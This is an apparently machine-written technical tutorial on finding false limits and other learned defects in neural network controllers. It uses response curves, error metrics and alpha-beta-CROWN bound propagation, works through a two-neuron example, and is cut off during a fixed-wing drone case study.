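# Inspecting trained neural network controllers for false limits and other learned defects

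## Controllers, limits and the defects a network can learn

A neural network controller is a trained neural network that controls a machine by turning measurements and a target into a command, often many times a second. Researchers first tried such networks on robot arms around 1990 and have since tried them on drones, aircraft and industrial processes, usually in place of an older control law. A network can follow its target closely in nearly every test and still have a fault that the tests did not trigger, such as an upper limit on its command that nobody designed. Recognising such a fault requires knowing what a sound controller's output looks like, so this section describes the older control laws first.

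In a car's cruise control, the driver sets a speed and a sensor measures the actual speed. The controller is the rule that turns these two speeds into a command, in this case how far to open the throttle. The throttle is the actuator, the part that physically carries out the command. The car, including its engine, its weight and the slope under it, is the plant, the thing being controlled. The controller and the plant form a closed loop because each command changes the speed, which then goes into the next command. A small mistake in one command therefore alters the next measurement, and the loop may correct the mistake or enlarge it.

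### The PID law

The commonest classical controller is the PID controller, short for proportional, integral and derivative. It computes

u = Kp · e + Ki · Σ(e · Δt) + Kd · (Δe / Δt)

where u is the command, e is the error (target minus measurement), Δt is the time step, Σ(e · Δt) is the running sum of past errors and Δe is the change in the error since the last step. Kp, Ki and Kd are the gains, three fixed numbers that an engineer tunes.

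Suppose a cruise control has Kp = 5, Ki = 0.5 and Kd = 2, with speeds in km/h and throttle in percent. If the car is 4 km/h too slow, the running sum of the error is 30, and the error is shrinking by 1 km/h every second, the command is 20 + 15 − 2 = 33 percent. The integral term matters most on a hill. If holding speed there takes 30 percent throttle, the proportional term alone can supply it only if the car stays 6 km/h slow all the way up. The running sum keeps growing as long as any error remains, so the integral term eventually supplies the whole 30 percent and the error disappears.

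Anyone who has the three gains can calculate the command for any error. Suppose engineers have tested this cruise control only with errors up to 10 km/h. They still know that the first term contributes 75 percent throttle at an error of 15 km/h, and that above 20 km/h that term alone exceeds full throttle. The car's motion is harder to predict. For example, the sum keeps growing while the throttle is at its limit, and the car then overshoots until the sum has fallen again. Control engineers call this windup.

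A trained network is also a fixed formula, and anyone with the weights can compute its output at any single input, but it has no short description that holds everywhere. It consists of many small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant and passes the result through a fixed curve called the activation function. Common choices are ReLU, which turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, and the S-shaped tanh and sigmoid, which level off at both ends. Training adjusts the weights until the output fits the training examples. Many settings of the weights fit those examples about equally well but disagree elsewhere, so a network has no equivalent of a PID controller's gains that an engineer could read off and trust at an untested error.

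### Two ways to train a network for control

In imitation learning, engineers record the inputs and commands of an existing controller (the teacher) and train the network to give the same command for the same inputs, usually by minimising the average squared difference between the two commands. The result depends on which situations the recordings cover and on any systematic tendencies in the teacher's commands.

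Reinforcement learning needs no teacher. The designer writes a reward, which for the car might be a penalty that grows with the speed error plus a smaller one for fuel. The training procedure tries out commands and adjusts the weights to favour those that led to a higher return, the total reward over a trial. Situations that seldom arise in the trials have little effect on the average return, so training does little to correct the network's behaviour in them. The fuel penalty can also push the network towards weaker commands than the designer wanted.

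Some methods fall between the two. In *Structure and Optimization of Parameters for Neural Network Controllers in Automatic Control*, Feofilov, Heiss and colleagues (2023) train one network to behave like the plant, then train the controller by passing the tracking error back through that network, so they need no teacher.

### Six defects and their response curves

The simplest way to see what a network has learned is to plot a response curve, which shows how the command changes with one input while the other inputs stay fixed. With the running sum and the rate of change at zero, the PID cruise control gives a straight line through the origin that flattens only at an error of 20 km/h, where the throttle is fully open. Negative commands mean braking. Six defects have recognisable shapes when compared with this line.

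| Defect | Command plotted against error | Behaviour of the car |
|---|---|---|
| False limit | Follows the line at first, then runs flat well below full throttle | Normal after small errors, too slow after large ones |
| Dead zone | Flat at zero on both sides of the origin, then rises | Speed wanders within a band around the target |
| Wrong-sign region | Crosses to the wrong side of zero over some interval of errors, then returns | Brakes when it should accelerate |
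| Constant bias | Correct slope, but the whole line sits too high or too low | Settles slightly off target even on a level road |
| Left-right asymmetry | Steeper, or reaching further, on one side of the origin | Corrects one direction briskly and the other sluggishly |
| Missing integral action | Nothing wrong on the curve; with a steady error the command stays level over time when it ought to climb | Slows on a hill and stays slow |

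A wrong-sign region does more damage than one would expect from its width. If the network brakes when the car is between 12 and 16 km/h below its target speed and behaves correctly elsewhere, a car that is 13 km/h too slow will keep slowing until it is 16 km/h below the target. There the command changes sign again and holds the car at that speed. The control loop now has a second resting point, and a test that starts close to the target speed never comes near it.

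A constant bias and missing integral action both leave a standing error, and a log of speeds may not be enough to tell them apart. The response curve distinguishes them because a bias makes it miss the origin, whereas without integral action it can pass exactly through the origin. In that case, the standing error grows with the steepness of the hill. A network whose only input is the present error cannot integrate because it has no record of past errors. Designers can supply the running sum as an input or give the network internal memory, though a network with bounded memory cannot integrate a steady error indefinitely.

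Several of these shapes can also be legitimate designs. Engineers sometimes add a dead zone to keep an actuator from making constant small movements. A car brakes harder than it accelerates, so an asymmetric curve may be right. Whether a shape or a limit is a defect depends on the plant and the specification.

### Real limits, chosen limits and false ones

A throttle cannot open past 100 percent, which is a real actuator limit. A manufacturer might also cap the throttle at 70 percent on icy roads for safety and write that limit into the specification. A false limit comes from the network's learned weights. For example, the network's command might stop increasing at 60 percent even though the throttle could open further and the specification would allow it.

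The three look alike on a plot, so telling them apart requires evidence from outside the network: the actuator's data sheet, the specification, or a reference controller whose output keeps rising where the network's output is flat. A network that reproduces a limit is not necessarily at fault. Feofilov and colleagues wanted a network to reproduce a plant with a rigid mechanical stop, where a part moves freely up to a fixed position and then stops abruptly. Their network, with six ReLU neurons in its hidden layer, matched the plant with an error of the order of 10⁻¹⁵, about the rounding error of the computer's arithmetic. A ReLU neuron's output has a sharp corner, so a network of these neurons can represent a sharp stop exactly.

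### Training data without large errors

A working controller keeps errors small, so recordings of it contain few large ones. If the teacher always held the car within 3 km/h of its target, the network has no example of what to do when the car is 15 km/h off its target, and its command there depends mostly on its architecture. *A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering* (2025) shows a similar effect outside control, in three networks that predict how far loaded soil settles over time. All three had similar training errors, 2 to 3 mm over two years of data, but their predictions differed when extended to ten years. The ReLU network's predictions grew in a straight line and missed by 104 mm, while those of the tanh and sigmoid networks levelled off too early and missed by 32 mm.

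ReLU networks typically extrapolate in straight lines. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained ReLU networks on various curved functions, then fitted straight lines to their predictions outside the training range, moving outwards from the origin. The lines accounted for more than 99 percent of the variation in every case, and the predictions often began to straighten close to the edge of the training data. The paper's proof covers idealised two-layer networks of infinite width, but the experiments found the same behaviour across different depths, widths and learning rates.

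This is partly good news for control, because the PID law is linear in its three inputs. Xu and colleagues prove that a ReLU network in their idealised setting recovers a linear target everywhere, given enough data extending in every direction from the origin. In their experiments the error grew much larger when some inputs took only positive or only negative values, or when one input never varied. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) later confirmed the favourable result, reporting much smaller errors when ReLU networks extrapolate straight lines than when they extrapolate quadratic or cubic curves. However, recordings of a PID controller can easily fail to extend in every direction, because a large error usually comes with a particular rate of change and running sum, and some combinations of the three never occur. A network trained on such data may extend a straight line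 with the wrong slope.

A controller with tanh or sigmoid neurons almost inevitably has a false limit somewhere. *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (Dakhmouche and Gorji, 2025) proves that such a network with a single input approaches a constant exponentially fast on each side of its training interval. The rate depends on the weights, so the theorem does not give the distance at which the command goes flat, which could be just past the training data or far beyond any error the machine will meet. Xu and colleagues found in experiments that tanh networks extrapolated well only when the target was also tanh-shaped and the training range was wide.

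The height of the plateau is no easier to guess. In the preprint *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained networks with 64 hidden neurons to compute x² between −3 and 3, where the largest training value is 9. Outside that interval, the sigmoid network kept rising and levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. An engineer who looked for the ceiling at the largest command in the training data would miss it. The unequal plateaus are also a left-right asymmetry. The team also tested GELU, a smoothed relative of ReLU common in large language models. A single GELU neuron is flat on one side, but 14 of the 15 GELU networks they trained grew without bound on both sides.

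Networks with very many inputs can behave in yet another way. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) fed image and text networks data increasingly unlike their training sets, across eight datasets. The predictions drifted towards one constant, roughly the best answer possible without using the input. Their measurements suggest that this happens because unfamiliar inputs match the learned weights poorly, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer until the fixed constants inside the network dominate the output. They also found exceptions, including inputs deliberately altered to fool the network.

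If a controller trained by imitation with squared error behaved this way, its constant output would be the teacher's average command. A steering controller whose teacher turned left as often as right would then barely steer in an unfamiliar scene. Its response would rise, fall back and stay near zero, which is worse than levelling off at a ceiling. This is an inference, because Kang and colleagues left imitation learning and reinforcement learning to future work. They did use the effect in an image-sorting task with an option to abstain. They trained the network to predict the reward of each choice, so that the constant output favoured abstaining, and the system abstained more often as the images became less familiar.

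The results of Xu and of Kang look contradictory, but Rocha and colleagues argue that each holds in its own setting. A network with few inputs, an unbounded output and no internal rescaling extrapolates in a straight line, while many inputs, a bounded output or rescaling between layers tend to produce a constant. That seems the best reading of the evidence so far, and it puts small controllers fed by a handful of sensors mostly in the first group and camera-fed ones nearer the second. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) derives a constant for another design, a pretrained classifier for tabular data, but the result depends mostly on the assumption that the model weighs all its stored examples about equally once an input is far away. Rocha and colleagues add that a constant may be more dangerous, because a plausible middling value arouses less suspicion than a visible runaway.

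Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, study a remedy for runaway outputs. Their example is a robot arm whose camera meets brighter light than in training and whose network then sends extreme voltages to the motors. They prove, for infinitely wide networks, that a single layer normalisation (a step that rescales the signals inside the network to a standard size) keeps the expected output bounded however far the input is from the training data. In their small experiments, the outputs of plain ReLU networks kept increasing, while those of the normalised networks "quickly saturate". One of the functions they tested was a straight line, the shape of a proportional controller's response. The added layer thus prevents runaway commands but imposes a limit whose value nobody chose.

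### Ceilings from the recordings and the software

More data on large errors will not help if the teacher was already at a limit when the engineers recorded it. Suppose they logged the cruise control in an economy mode that caps the throttle at 60 percent. The network learns the cap from thousands of consistent examples and reproduces it in normal driving. Its output matches the recordings perfectly, so the fault shows up only when engineers compare that output with the throttle's real range. If the flat stretch of capped output lies at the edge of the data, a ReLU network will tend to extend it indefinitely. Feofilov and colleagues recommend training data in which the plant reaches its limits in about half the examples and stays clear of them in the other half. They also recommend including cases where it reaches several limits, both separately and together. They base this on experience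 and report no comparison with other proportions.

A bounded output function can also create a false limit. Many designers end the network with u = u_max · tanh(z), where z is the last weighted sum, so the command can never exceed u_max. If u_max is smaller than the actuator's range, the network can't use the full range. Even when u_max is correct, the output approaches it slowly. Reaching 95 percent of u_max takes z = 1.83, 99 percent takes z = 2.65, and no finite z gives 100 percent. Training also corrects errors less effectively near the limit, because the correction passed back through tanh is multiplied by 1 − tanh²(z). At 99 percent of u_max this factor is about 0.02, so an error there changes the weights about one fiftieth as much as the same error near zero.

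A ceiling can also come from code that runs before the network. Training software commonly rescales each sensor reading by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, then clips extreme results. Stable-Baselines3, a widely used open-source library for reinforcement learning, clips at ten standard deviations by default in its normalisation wrapper, VecNormalize. If speed errors during training averaged zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 km/h, errors of 5 km/h and 50 km/h reach the network as the same number. Increasing the error beyond 5 km/h therefore doesn't change the network's command, whatever its activation function. An inspector who tests the network without its wrapper will miss this limit.

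### An early case: the robot arm of 1991

An early example of this kind of defect comes from Jack's (1991) master's thesis at the University of Western Ontario. Jack wanted to move a simulated two-joint robot arm between positions as quickly as possible. The fastest motions drive the motors at their torque limits and switch abruptly from one limit to the other, which is known as bang-bang control. An optimisation program could find nearly optimal motions but took minutes for each, so Jack trained a network of only 20 neurons, with bounded outputs, to imitate the optimiser's torques, given the arm's position, its velocity and the distance to the goal.

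The chapter *Maximum Torque Path Planning* describes a network first trained on 542 examples and tested on 532 others. It did visibly worse on the test set, so Jack merged the two sets and trained it further, which left him without an independent check. The arm reached its goal on all ten test paths, a perfect score if arrival is the only criterion, but never in near-optimal time. Some motions took almost three times as long as the optimiser's. The balance between the two joints' torques was about right, but the torques often fell short of the limit.

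In *Maximum Torque with Scaled Neural Network*, Jack next left the network unchanged and enlarged its output. A short routine scaled both torques up together until the larger one reached the motor's limit, and switched off when both fell below 2 newton-metres so that the arm could settle. In seven of the ten cases, the motion time now fell between the optimiser's and the unscaled network's, and one case became clearly worse. The comparison is rough because Jack had to count the arm as arrived within 10 degrees of the goal, where he had earlier required 5. Still, the motors and the task had not changed, so much of the lost time must have come from the network outputting less torque than the motors could supply.

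It is less certain that that restraint was a false limit in the strict sense. In *Discussion and Conclusions*, Jack calls sudden switching "unnatural" for neural networks, which suggests another explanation. A smooth function fitted to a jump between two limits has to pass through every value in between, and with 20 neurons the transition may be wide. Response curves could have distinguished the two explanations, because a false limit would keep the controller's output below the motor's limit however far the arm was from the switching point, while a smoothed jump would reach the motor's limit once the arm was far enough away.

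## A two-neuron controller with a false limit

Two neurons are enough to build a controller with a false limit, and a network that small lets a reader check every step of an inspection by hand. The network in this example was constructed rather than trained, and it has never been run on a machine. Its weights are round numbers to keep the arithmetic short.

The reference controller is u = e, a proportional controller with a gain of 1, for errors e from −10 to 10. The actuator accepts any command from −10 to 10, and the specification requires the command to equal the error over that whole range. The network is

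N(e) = ReLU(e + 3) − ReLU(e − 3) − 3

Call the two neurons A = ReLU(e + 3) and B = ReLU(e − 3), so that N = A − B − 3.

| Error e | A | B | Network's command N(e) | Reference minus network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0 | 0 | −3 | −7 |
| −3 | 0 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 13 | 7 | 3 | 7 |

Between −3 and 3, only A is on, and the network matches the reference exactly. Above 3, B turns on and cancels every further increase in A, so the command stays at 3. Below −3, both neurons are off, so the command is the constant −3. Neither the actuator nor the specification requires a limit at 3, so it is a false limit.

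The two ends of the response curve look alike but have different causes. Deleting neuron B would remove the upper limit and leave the lower one where it was. In a two-neuron network, anyone can see this from the weights. In a network with hundreds of neurons, many of them may contribute to the same cancellation, and reading the weights is unlikely to reveal it.

### Average error and worst-case error

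Suppose an engineer tests the network on errors recorded from a loop that was working well, and that these errors follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The network is wrong only when the error is larger than 3 in size, which happens in 0.27 percent of samples. It then misses by the amount beyond 3. The mean square error is therefore

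MSE = 2 · ∫₃^∞ (e − 3)² φ(e) de

where φ is the height of the bell curve and the factor 2 accounts for the two sides. Multiplying out the square and integrating term by term gives

MSE = 2 · [10 · Q(3) − 3 · φ(3)]

where Q(3) = 0.0013499 is the probability of a sample above 3 and φ(3) = 0.0044318. The bracket is 0.0134990 − 0.0132955, about 0.00020, so the mean square error is about 0.00041. Its square root, the root mean square error, is 0.020. R-squared, the share of the reference's variation that the network reproduces, is 1 − 0.00041 = 0.9996, because the variance of the reference's commands is 1.

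The two-neuron network's worst-case error is 7, at e = 10 and e = −10. Its root mean square error is only 0.020, which an engineer could easily take for harmless imprecision. A network whose command was always 0.02 too high would have the same root mean square error, but its worst-case error would be 0.02, which is 1/350 of the two-neuron network's.

The misses are rare and, in this test, small. Samples above 3 exceed it by only 0.28 on average, because the bell curve falls so steeply. An error larger than 6 in size turns up about once in 500 million samples. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help much. A test set of 1,000 samples contains fewer than three beyond the limit on average, and about 7 percent of such sets contain none. A much larger set would only give the figure of 0.020 to more decimal places.

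If the engineer spreads the test errors evenly from −10 to 10, the mean square error becomes (1/20) · 2 · (7³/3) = 11.43, and the score drops sharply.

| Measure | Normally distributed errors | Errors spread evenly from −10 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Samples beyond the limit | 0.27% | 70% |
| Root mean square error | 0.020 | 3.38 |
| R-squared | 0.9996 | 0.66 |
| Worst-case error from −10 to 10 | 7 | 7 |

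Both average scores are correct. The figure of 0.020 describes ordinary running and would be the right one to quote for a machine that never had a large error. But large errors do occur, for instance at start-up or after a sudden change of target, and with this network the machine might then take much longer to reach its target. The worst-case error is the same in both columns because it depends on the stated range of inputs, not on how often each input occurs.

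By the same arithmetic, further training on the recorded errors would do little to remove the limit. The loss is already 0.0004, and neuron B receives corrections only from the 0.13 percent of examples in which the error exceeds 3.

### Sweeping the input and searching for the largest difference

To plot the response curve, the engineer feeds the network e = −10, −9, −8 and so on up to 10. With one input this takes 21 evaluations, and the flat stretches are obvious. The slope is 1 between −3 and 3, where only A contributes, and 1 − 1 = 0 above 3, where B cancels A. For larger networks, ordinary machine-learning software can compute the slope at any chosen input. A real actuator limit also gives a slope of zero, but here the reference keeps rising, so the limit is false.

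Sweeps require much more computation as the number of inputs grows. Testing 21 values of each input takes about 4 million combinations for five inputs and about 17 trillion for ten. A sweep can also miss a narrow fault that lies between two grid points.

The usual alternative is to use an optimiser to search for the input where the network and the reference differ most. At e = 5, the difference is 2 and grows by 1 for each unit of error, so an optimiser that starts there and follows the slope increases e until it reaches the edge of the range at e = 10, where the difference is 7. If it starts at e = 1, however, the difference and its slope are both zero, so the optimiser has no direction to follow.

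Thirty percent of evenly spread starting points stall in this way. Ten random starts would almost certainly include one that works, since all ten stall only about 6 times in a million. If the engineer instead takes the ten starting points from the recorded errors, all ten stall 97 percent of the time. The search is then nearly as unlikely to reveal the limit as the average score was, and for the same reason.

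A violation found by search is conclusive, because anyone can evaluate the network at e = 10 and confirm the difference of 7. If the search finds none, the optimiser may have looked in the wrong places. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on an annual contest between tools that prove or refute properties of networks. One entrant, SobolBox, used sampling and local optimisation. When it found no violation, it could declare the property true with "high confidence" but without proof. The organisers counted 55 of its results as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, and 437 when they allowed a tolerance of one millionth in checking counterexamples. The winning tool, which constructs proofs, had no such results under either rule.

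### Bounds from plain intervals

A proof has to cover every error from −10 to 10, including the infinitely many that no test will try. Bound propagation covers them all by passing the whole range through the network at once and calculating guaranteed bounds on the values at each step.

In its simplest form, the method treats each quantity as an interval. If e lies between −10 and 10, then e + 3 lies between −7 and 13, and A between 0 and 13. Similarly, e − 3 lies between −13 and 7, and B between 0 and 7. The upper bound on A − B − 3 is therefore 13 − 0 − 3 = 10, and the lower bound is 0 − 7 − 3 = −10.

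So the command lies between −10 and 10. This is correct but doesn't reveal the false limit, because a perfect controller has the same range. Interval arithmetic treats A and B as independent, although the same error e determines both. A command of 10 would need A to be 13, which happens only at e = 10, and B to be 0, which happens only when e is 3 or less.

Wang, Pei and colleagues illustrate this dependency problem in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* with the expression 2x − x. It equals x, so it lies between 0 and 1 when x does, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 2. Their tool, ReluVal, carries formulas in terms of the input through the network wherever it can, so such terms cancel. When a neuron might be either on or off, as A and B both might here, the tool uses numerical bounds instead and no longer records how the neuron's value depends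 on the input.

ReluVal's other remedy is to cut the input range into pieces and bound each one separately. For the two-neuron network, four pieces of width 5 lower the upper bound from 10 to 8, and eight pieces of width 2.5 lower it to 5.5, which proves that the network can never output 6. Wang, Pei and colleagues prove that this method can reach any desired precision in finitely many steps, but the number of steps can be large. On a piece entirely above 3, the bound exceeds the true value by the width of the piece, so lowering the bound to 3.01 takes about 700 pieces between 3 and 10 alone.

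### Bounds from straight lines

A better method replaces each uncertain neuron with two straight lines, one that is never below its output and one that is never above it. The lines still contain e, so the connection between A and B survives. Researchers call this a linear relaxation. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give the lines for a ReLU neuron whose input z can range from a negative number l to a positive number h:

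α · z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ h · (z − l) / (h − l)

The upper line joins the two ends of the neuron's curve. The lower line passes through the origin with a slope α, which may be any number from 0 to 1.

To find the largest possible command, take the upper line for A, because A is added, and the lower line for B, because B is subtracted. A's input runs from −7 to 13, so the two lines are

A ≤ (13/20) · (e + 10) = 0.65e + 6.5

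B ≥ α · (e − 3)

Substituting them into N = A − B − 3 gives

N(e) ≤ (0.65 − α) · e + 3.5 + 3α

The right-hand side is linear in e, so its largest value is at one end of the range. It reaches 10 at e = 10 when α = 0 and at e = −10 when α = 1, so neither choice improves on plain intervals. When α = 0.65, the coefficient of e is zero and the bound is 3.5 + 1.95 = 5.45 for every error.

A single calculation over the whole range thus proves that the network can never output 6. An optimiser can find the slope α. For α below 0.65, the bound equals 10 − 7α, so the optimiser can lower it step by step by increasing α. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so stopping the optimiser early only leaves the bound looser.

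The remaining gap between 5.45 and the true maximum of 3 comes from neuron A. At e = 3 its output is 6, while the upper line is at 8.45.

Straight lines can also confirm the worst-case error. Bounding the network and the reference separately would be wasteful, since a command between −5.45 and 5.45 and a reference between −10 and 10 could differ by as much as 15.45. It is better to subtract the reference inside the formula. For the lowest possible value of N(e) − e, take the lower line for A with slope 1, which is e + 3, and the upper line for B, which is 0.35e + 3.5. This gives

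N(e) − e ≥ (e + 3) − (0.35e + 3.5) − 3 − e = −0.35e − 3.5

The lowest value in the range is −7, at e = 10. A mirrored calculation gives 7 as the highest. The search had already found a difference of 7, and these calculations show that no input gives a larger one, so the worst-case error is exactly 7.

### Splitting into cases

Most of the looseness disappears if the proof considers separately whether each neuron is on or off.

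| Neuron A | Neuron B | Errors in this case | Command |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | −3 to 3 | e, so at most 3 |
| On | On | 3 to 10 | 3 |
| Off | Off | −10 to −3 | −3 |
| Off | On | None | Impossible |

Each neuron is now an exact straight line within its case, and the upper bound is exactly 3.

To obtain this result, a program must also use the conditions that define each case. When A is on and B is off, the formula reduces to N = e. If the program still lets e run up to 10, the bound is 10, which is worse than before the split. But B is off only when e − 3 is zero or negative, so in a network with one input the program can limit e to at most 3. In a deep network, the inputs that turn off a certain neuron in the third layer may form a complicated region that no simple range describes.

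Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, put the condition into the bound itself with a multiplier β, which may be any number from zero upwards. Since e − 3 is never positive in this case, subtracting β times it can never make the formula too small:

N(e) ≤ e − β · (e − 3)

The bound is 10 when β = 0 and 3 when β = 1. As with α, an optimiser can find the best value of β, and every permitted value gives a true bound.

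The multipliers also rule out the impossible case. With A off and B on, the formula is N = −e, and the conditions are e + 3 ≤ 0 and e − 3 ≥ 0. Giving these conditions multipliers of b and 1 + b cancels e and leaves a bound of −3 − 6b. Since b can be arbitrarily large, the bound has no lower limit, so no input belongs to this case and the program can discard it.

Earlier tools passed each case to a general-purpose linear programming solver, which handles such conditions but is hard to run on graphics processors. Wang, Zhang and colleagues report that their method was up to a thousand times faster than solver-based splitting on a standard set of image-recognition problems.

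The order of splitting affects the amount of work. Splitting on A alone gives an upper bound of 3. When A is on, N = e − B, and the lower line for B with slope 1 gives N ≤ e − (e − 3) = 3. When A is off, the command is at most −3. Splitting on B alone leaves the bound at 5.45 in both cases if the program keeps the old range for A's input. With n uncertain neurons there are up to 2ⁿ cases, or about 10¹⁵ for fifty neurons, so tools estimate which split will improve the bound most and try it first.

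A program can also split the input range and apply the straight lines to each half. Here, a single cut at e = 0 gives the exact answer. For positive errors, A is always on and the bound is 3, while for negative errors, B is always off and the bound is 0. Plain intervals needed eight pieces to reach 5.5.

### From the example to alpha-beta-CROWN

The verification tool alpha-beta-CROWN combines these steps. CROWN is a method for carrying straight-line bounds backwards through a network from its output to its input, and alpha and beta are the slopes and multipliers that the tool optimises. The derivation above used the same method in one step, starting from A − B − 3 and replacing each neuron with a line in e. In a deeper network, the tool repeats the replacement layer by layer. It must first find each neuron's input range, which it can do by treating that neuron as the network's output. Li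 and colleagues estimate that one backward pass takes about as much computation as a gradient.

They describe a typical run in three stages, and the run would end at a different stage for each of three properties of the two-neuron network. The tool first searches for a counterexample from many starting points at once. For the property "the command is always below 2", it would quickly find one, such as an error of 5, where the command is 3. If the search finds nothing, the tool makes a single pass with straight-line bounds. That pass would prove "the command is always below 6", because its upper bound is 5.45.

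"The command is always below 4" is also true, but a bound of 5.45 is too loose to prove it. The tool then starts splitting, and one split lowers the bound to 3. On harder problems, it keeps splitting only the pieces whose bounds are still inconclusive, while searching them for counterexamples. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once. If the tool reaches the time limit before it finishes, it reports that it has no answer.

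Li and colleagues recommend splitting on the inputs for controllers, which often have few inputs. The number of pieces still grows quickly, and eight intervals for each of five inputs make 32,768. The tool can cut either the longest side of a piece or the side along which the bound changes most. Li and colleagues usually prefer the second option.

In the 2025 competition, alpha-beta-CROWN came first of seven tools. In the main track it settled 2,575 problems, 1,493 with a proof and 1,082 with a counterexample, while the runner-up, NeuralSAT, settled 2,437. When the organisers allowed the small tolerance, it had the highest or joint-highest score on all sixteen groups of problems. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools seem to be converging on the same combination of straight-line bounds, splitting and graphics processors. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural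 Networks Using α,β-CROWN* shows that engineers can also run the tool from MATLAB, using aircraft networks as the example.

The networks in the competition had between about a hundred and 138 million parameters. The largest was an image classifier, and the properties to be proved concerned changes to the pixels of a given picture, in some problems a single pixel. A useful property of a controller covers its whole operating range, and the control problems in the competition used far smaller networks. One group of problems required safety proofs over the entire permitted range of two to six state variables, with networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. Another, on the stability of a simulated quadrotor, used 275 parameters. These tools therefore seem able to check a controller that takes input from a handful of sensors. They probably can't cover the whole range of possible images for a camera-fed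 controller, unless the engineer can describe those images with a few variables.

Rounding errors can make a proved claim false in practice. The competition organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one computer but satisfied it on another, because the computers rounded numbers differently. In the two-neuron network, the command never exceeds 3 in exact arithmetic, but a rounding error in the last digit could push it above 3. Proving a slightly weaker claim, such as that the command stays below 3.001, avoids this problem. The tools may also contain bugs, so the competition includes problems whose answers the organisers know in advance.

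### Choosing a property that the defect breaks

Even a good tool checks only the property that the engineer specifies. A natural first property to check is that the command stays within the actuator's range, from −10 to 10. Plain intervals are enough to prove this for the two-neuron network in one pass. The proof is correct, but the network still has the false limit. A network that always outputs zero would also pass. A property that only forbids excessive commands cannot expose a false limit, because a false limit makes commands smaller.

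To expose the limit, the property must set a minimum output, for example "when the error is 6 or more, the command is at least 6". For errors from 6 to 10, both neurons are always on and the command is exactly 3. Every input in this region is a counterexample, so a search finds one on its first try. The earlier bound of 5.45 had already disproved the property without a counterexample by showing that the network cannot output 6.

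The threshold matters too. The defective network satisfies "at least 2 when the error is 6 or more", and raising the minimum to 6 would still miss a different network whose command levelled off at 6. The property also needs a matching version for negative errors, since the two limits here have separate causes and someone might repair only one.

A stricter property requires the network's output to stay within a band around the reference, for instance never more than 0.5 away from it. The two-neuron network violates this once the error exceeds 3.5. One group of problems in the 2025 competition has this form. The tool must show that a controller steering a taxiing aircraft from camera images keeps its command within a margin of a simple linear model. Earlier researchers had joined the controller to a network that generates the images, which reduced the inputs to four, two for the aircraft's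 position and heading and two for variations in the scene.

Requirements on the slope also need careful wording. The competition includes properties under which a larger input must give a larger output. If an engineer writes this for a controller as "the command never falls when the error rises", the two-neuron network passes, because a flat line never falls. The property should specify a minimum rise, such as at least 0.5 for each unit of error.

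With several inputs, the engineer must also set conditions on the others. In the cruise control with gains of 5, 0.5 and 2, an error of 6 km/h contributes 30 percent throttle, but a rapidly shrinking error may rightly reduce the total. A fair property would require at least 30 percent, minus some tolerance, when the error is 6 km/h or more, the running sum is not negative and the error is not shrinking. Each of these conditions limits the range of one input, but more complicated conditions need an extra step. Li and colleagues rewrite "if the condition holds, the command is large enough" as "either the condition fails or the command is large enough", and the tool then checks that it can prove one or the other for each piece of the input range.

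A minimum-output property can also help repair the defect. Li and colleagues describe training methods that include the verifier's bounds in the loss. This is possible because the bounds change smoothly enough with the weights for gradients to pass through them. The two-neuron network falls 3 short of the property "at least 6 when the error is 6 or more", so the property would add 3 to the loss and push the weights towards larger commands. The recorded errors could hardly do this, since almost none of them exceeded 6.

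## A fixed-wing drone controller compared with its autopilot's PID gains

The two-neuron controller had a single input, so one curve showed everything it could do. An aircraft controller has many inputs, and its commands also depend on what happened a moment earlier. In *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs*, Bøhn, Coates and colleagues (2021) trained such a controller and flew it on a real drone. They then reduced the network to a few gains and compared them with those of the drone's usual PID autopilot.

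The aircraft was a Skywalker X8, a 3.8 kg flying wing with a propeller and no rudder. It steers with two elevons, one hinged flap on each wing, which can move up to 30 degrees either way. Moving both in the same direction pitches the nose up or down, and moving them in opposite directions rolls the aircraft. The network had to hold the roll and pitch angles set by a pilot or guidance system.

The network receives a new set of 14 values fifty times a second. Each set contains the three rotation rates, two angles describing how the air meets the aircraft, the airspeed, the roll and pitch angles, the errors in roll and pitch, the running sum of each error, and the network's last command to each elevon. The input is the latest ten sets, or 140 numbers. The network's two outputs pass through a tanh function, and the software adds them to the elevon setting for level flight.

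The running sums leak, because the software multiplies the old sum by 0.99 at each step before adding the new error. A steady error of 1 brings the sum to about 63 in the first two seconds and it eventually levels off at 100, whereas a PID controller's sum would keep growing.

### Training and flight results

The team trained the network by reinforcement learning in a simulator, varying the simulated aircraft, the wind and the sensor noise. The reward gave points for every step in which the roll and pitch errors were within 3 degrees, and a smaller number for slow rotation. Separate penalties discouraged abrupt or large commands. Performance levelled off after about 40,000 steps, or 13 minutes of simulated flight. A version trained for only 10,000 steps, about three minutes, could fly the real aircraft but could not follow the most aggressive manoeuvres. These figures exclude 100 seconds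 of random commands that the team collected before training.

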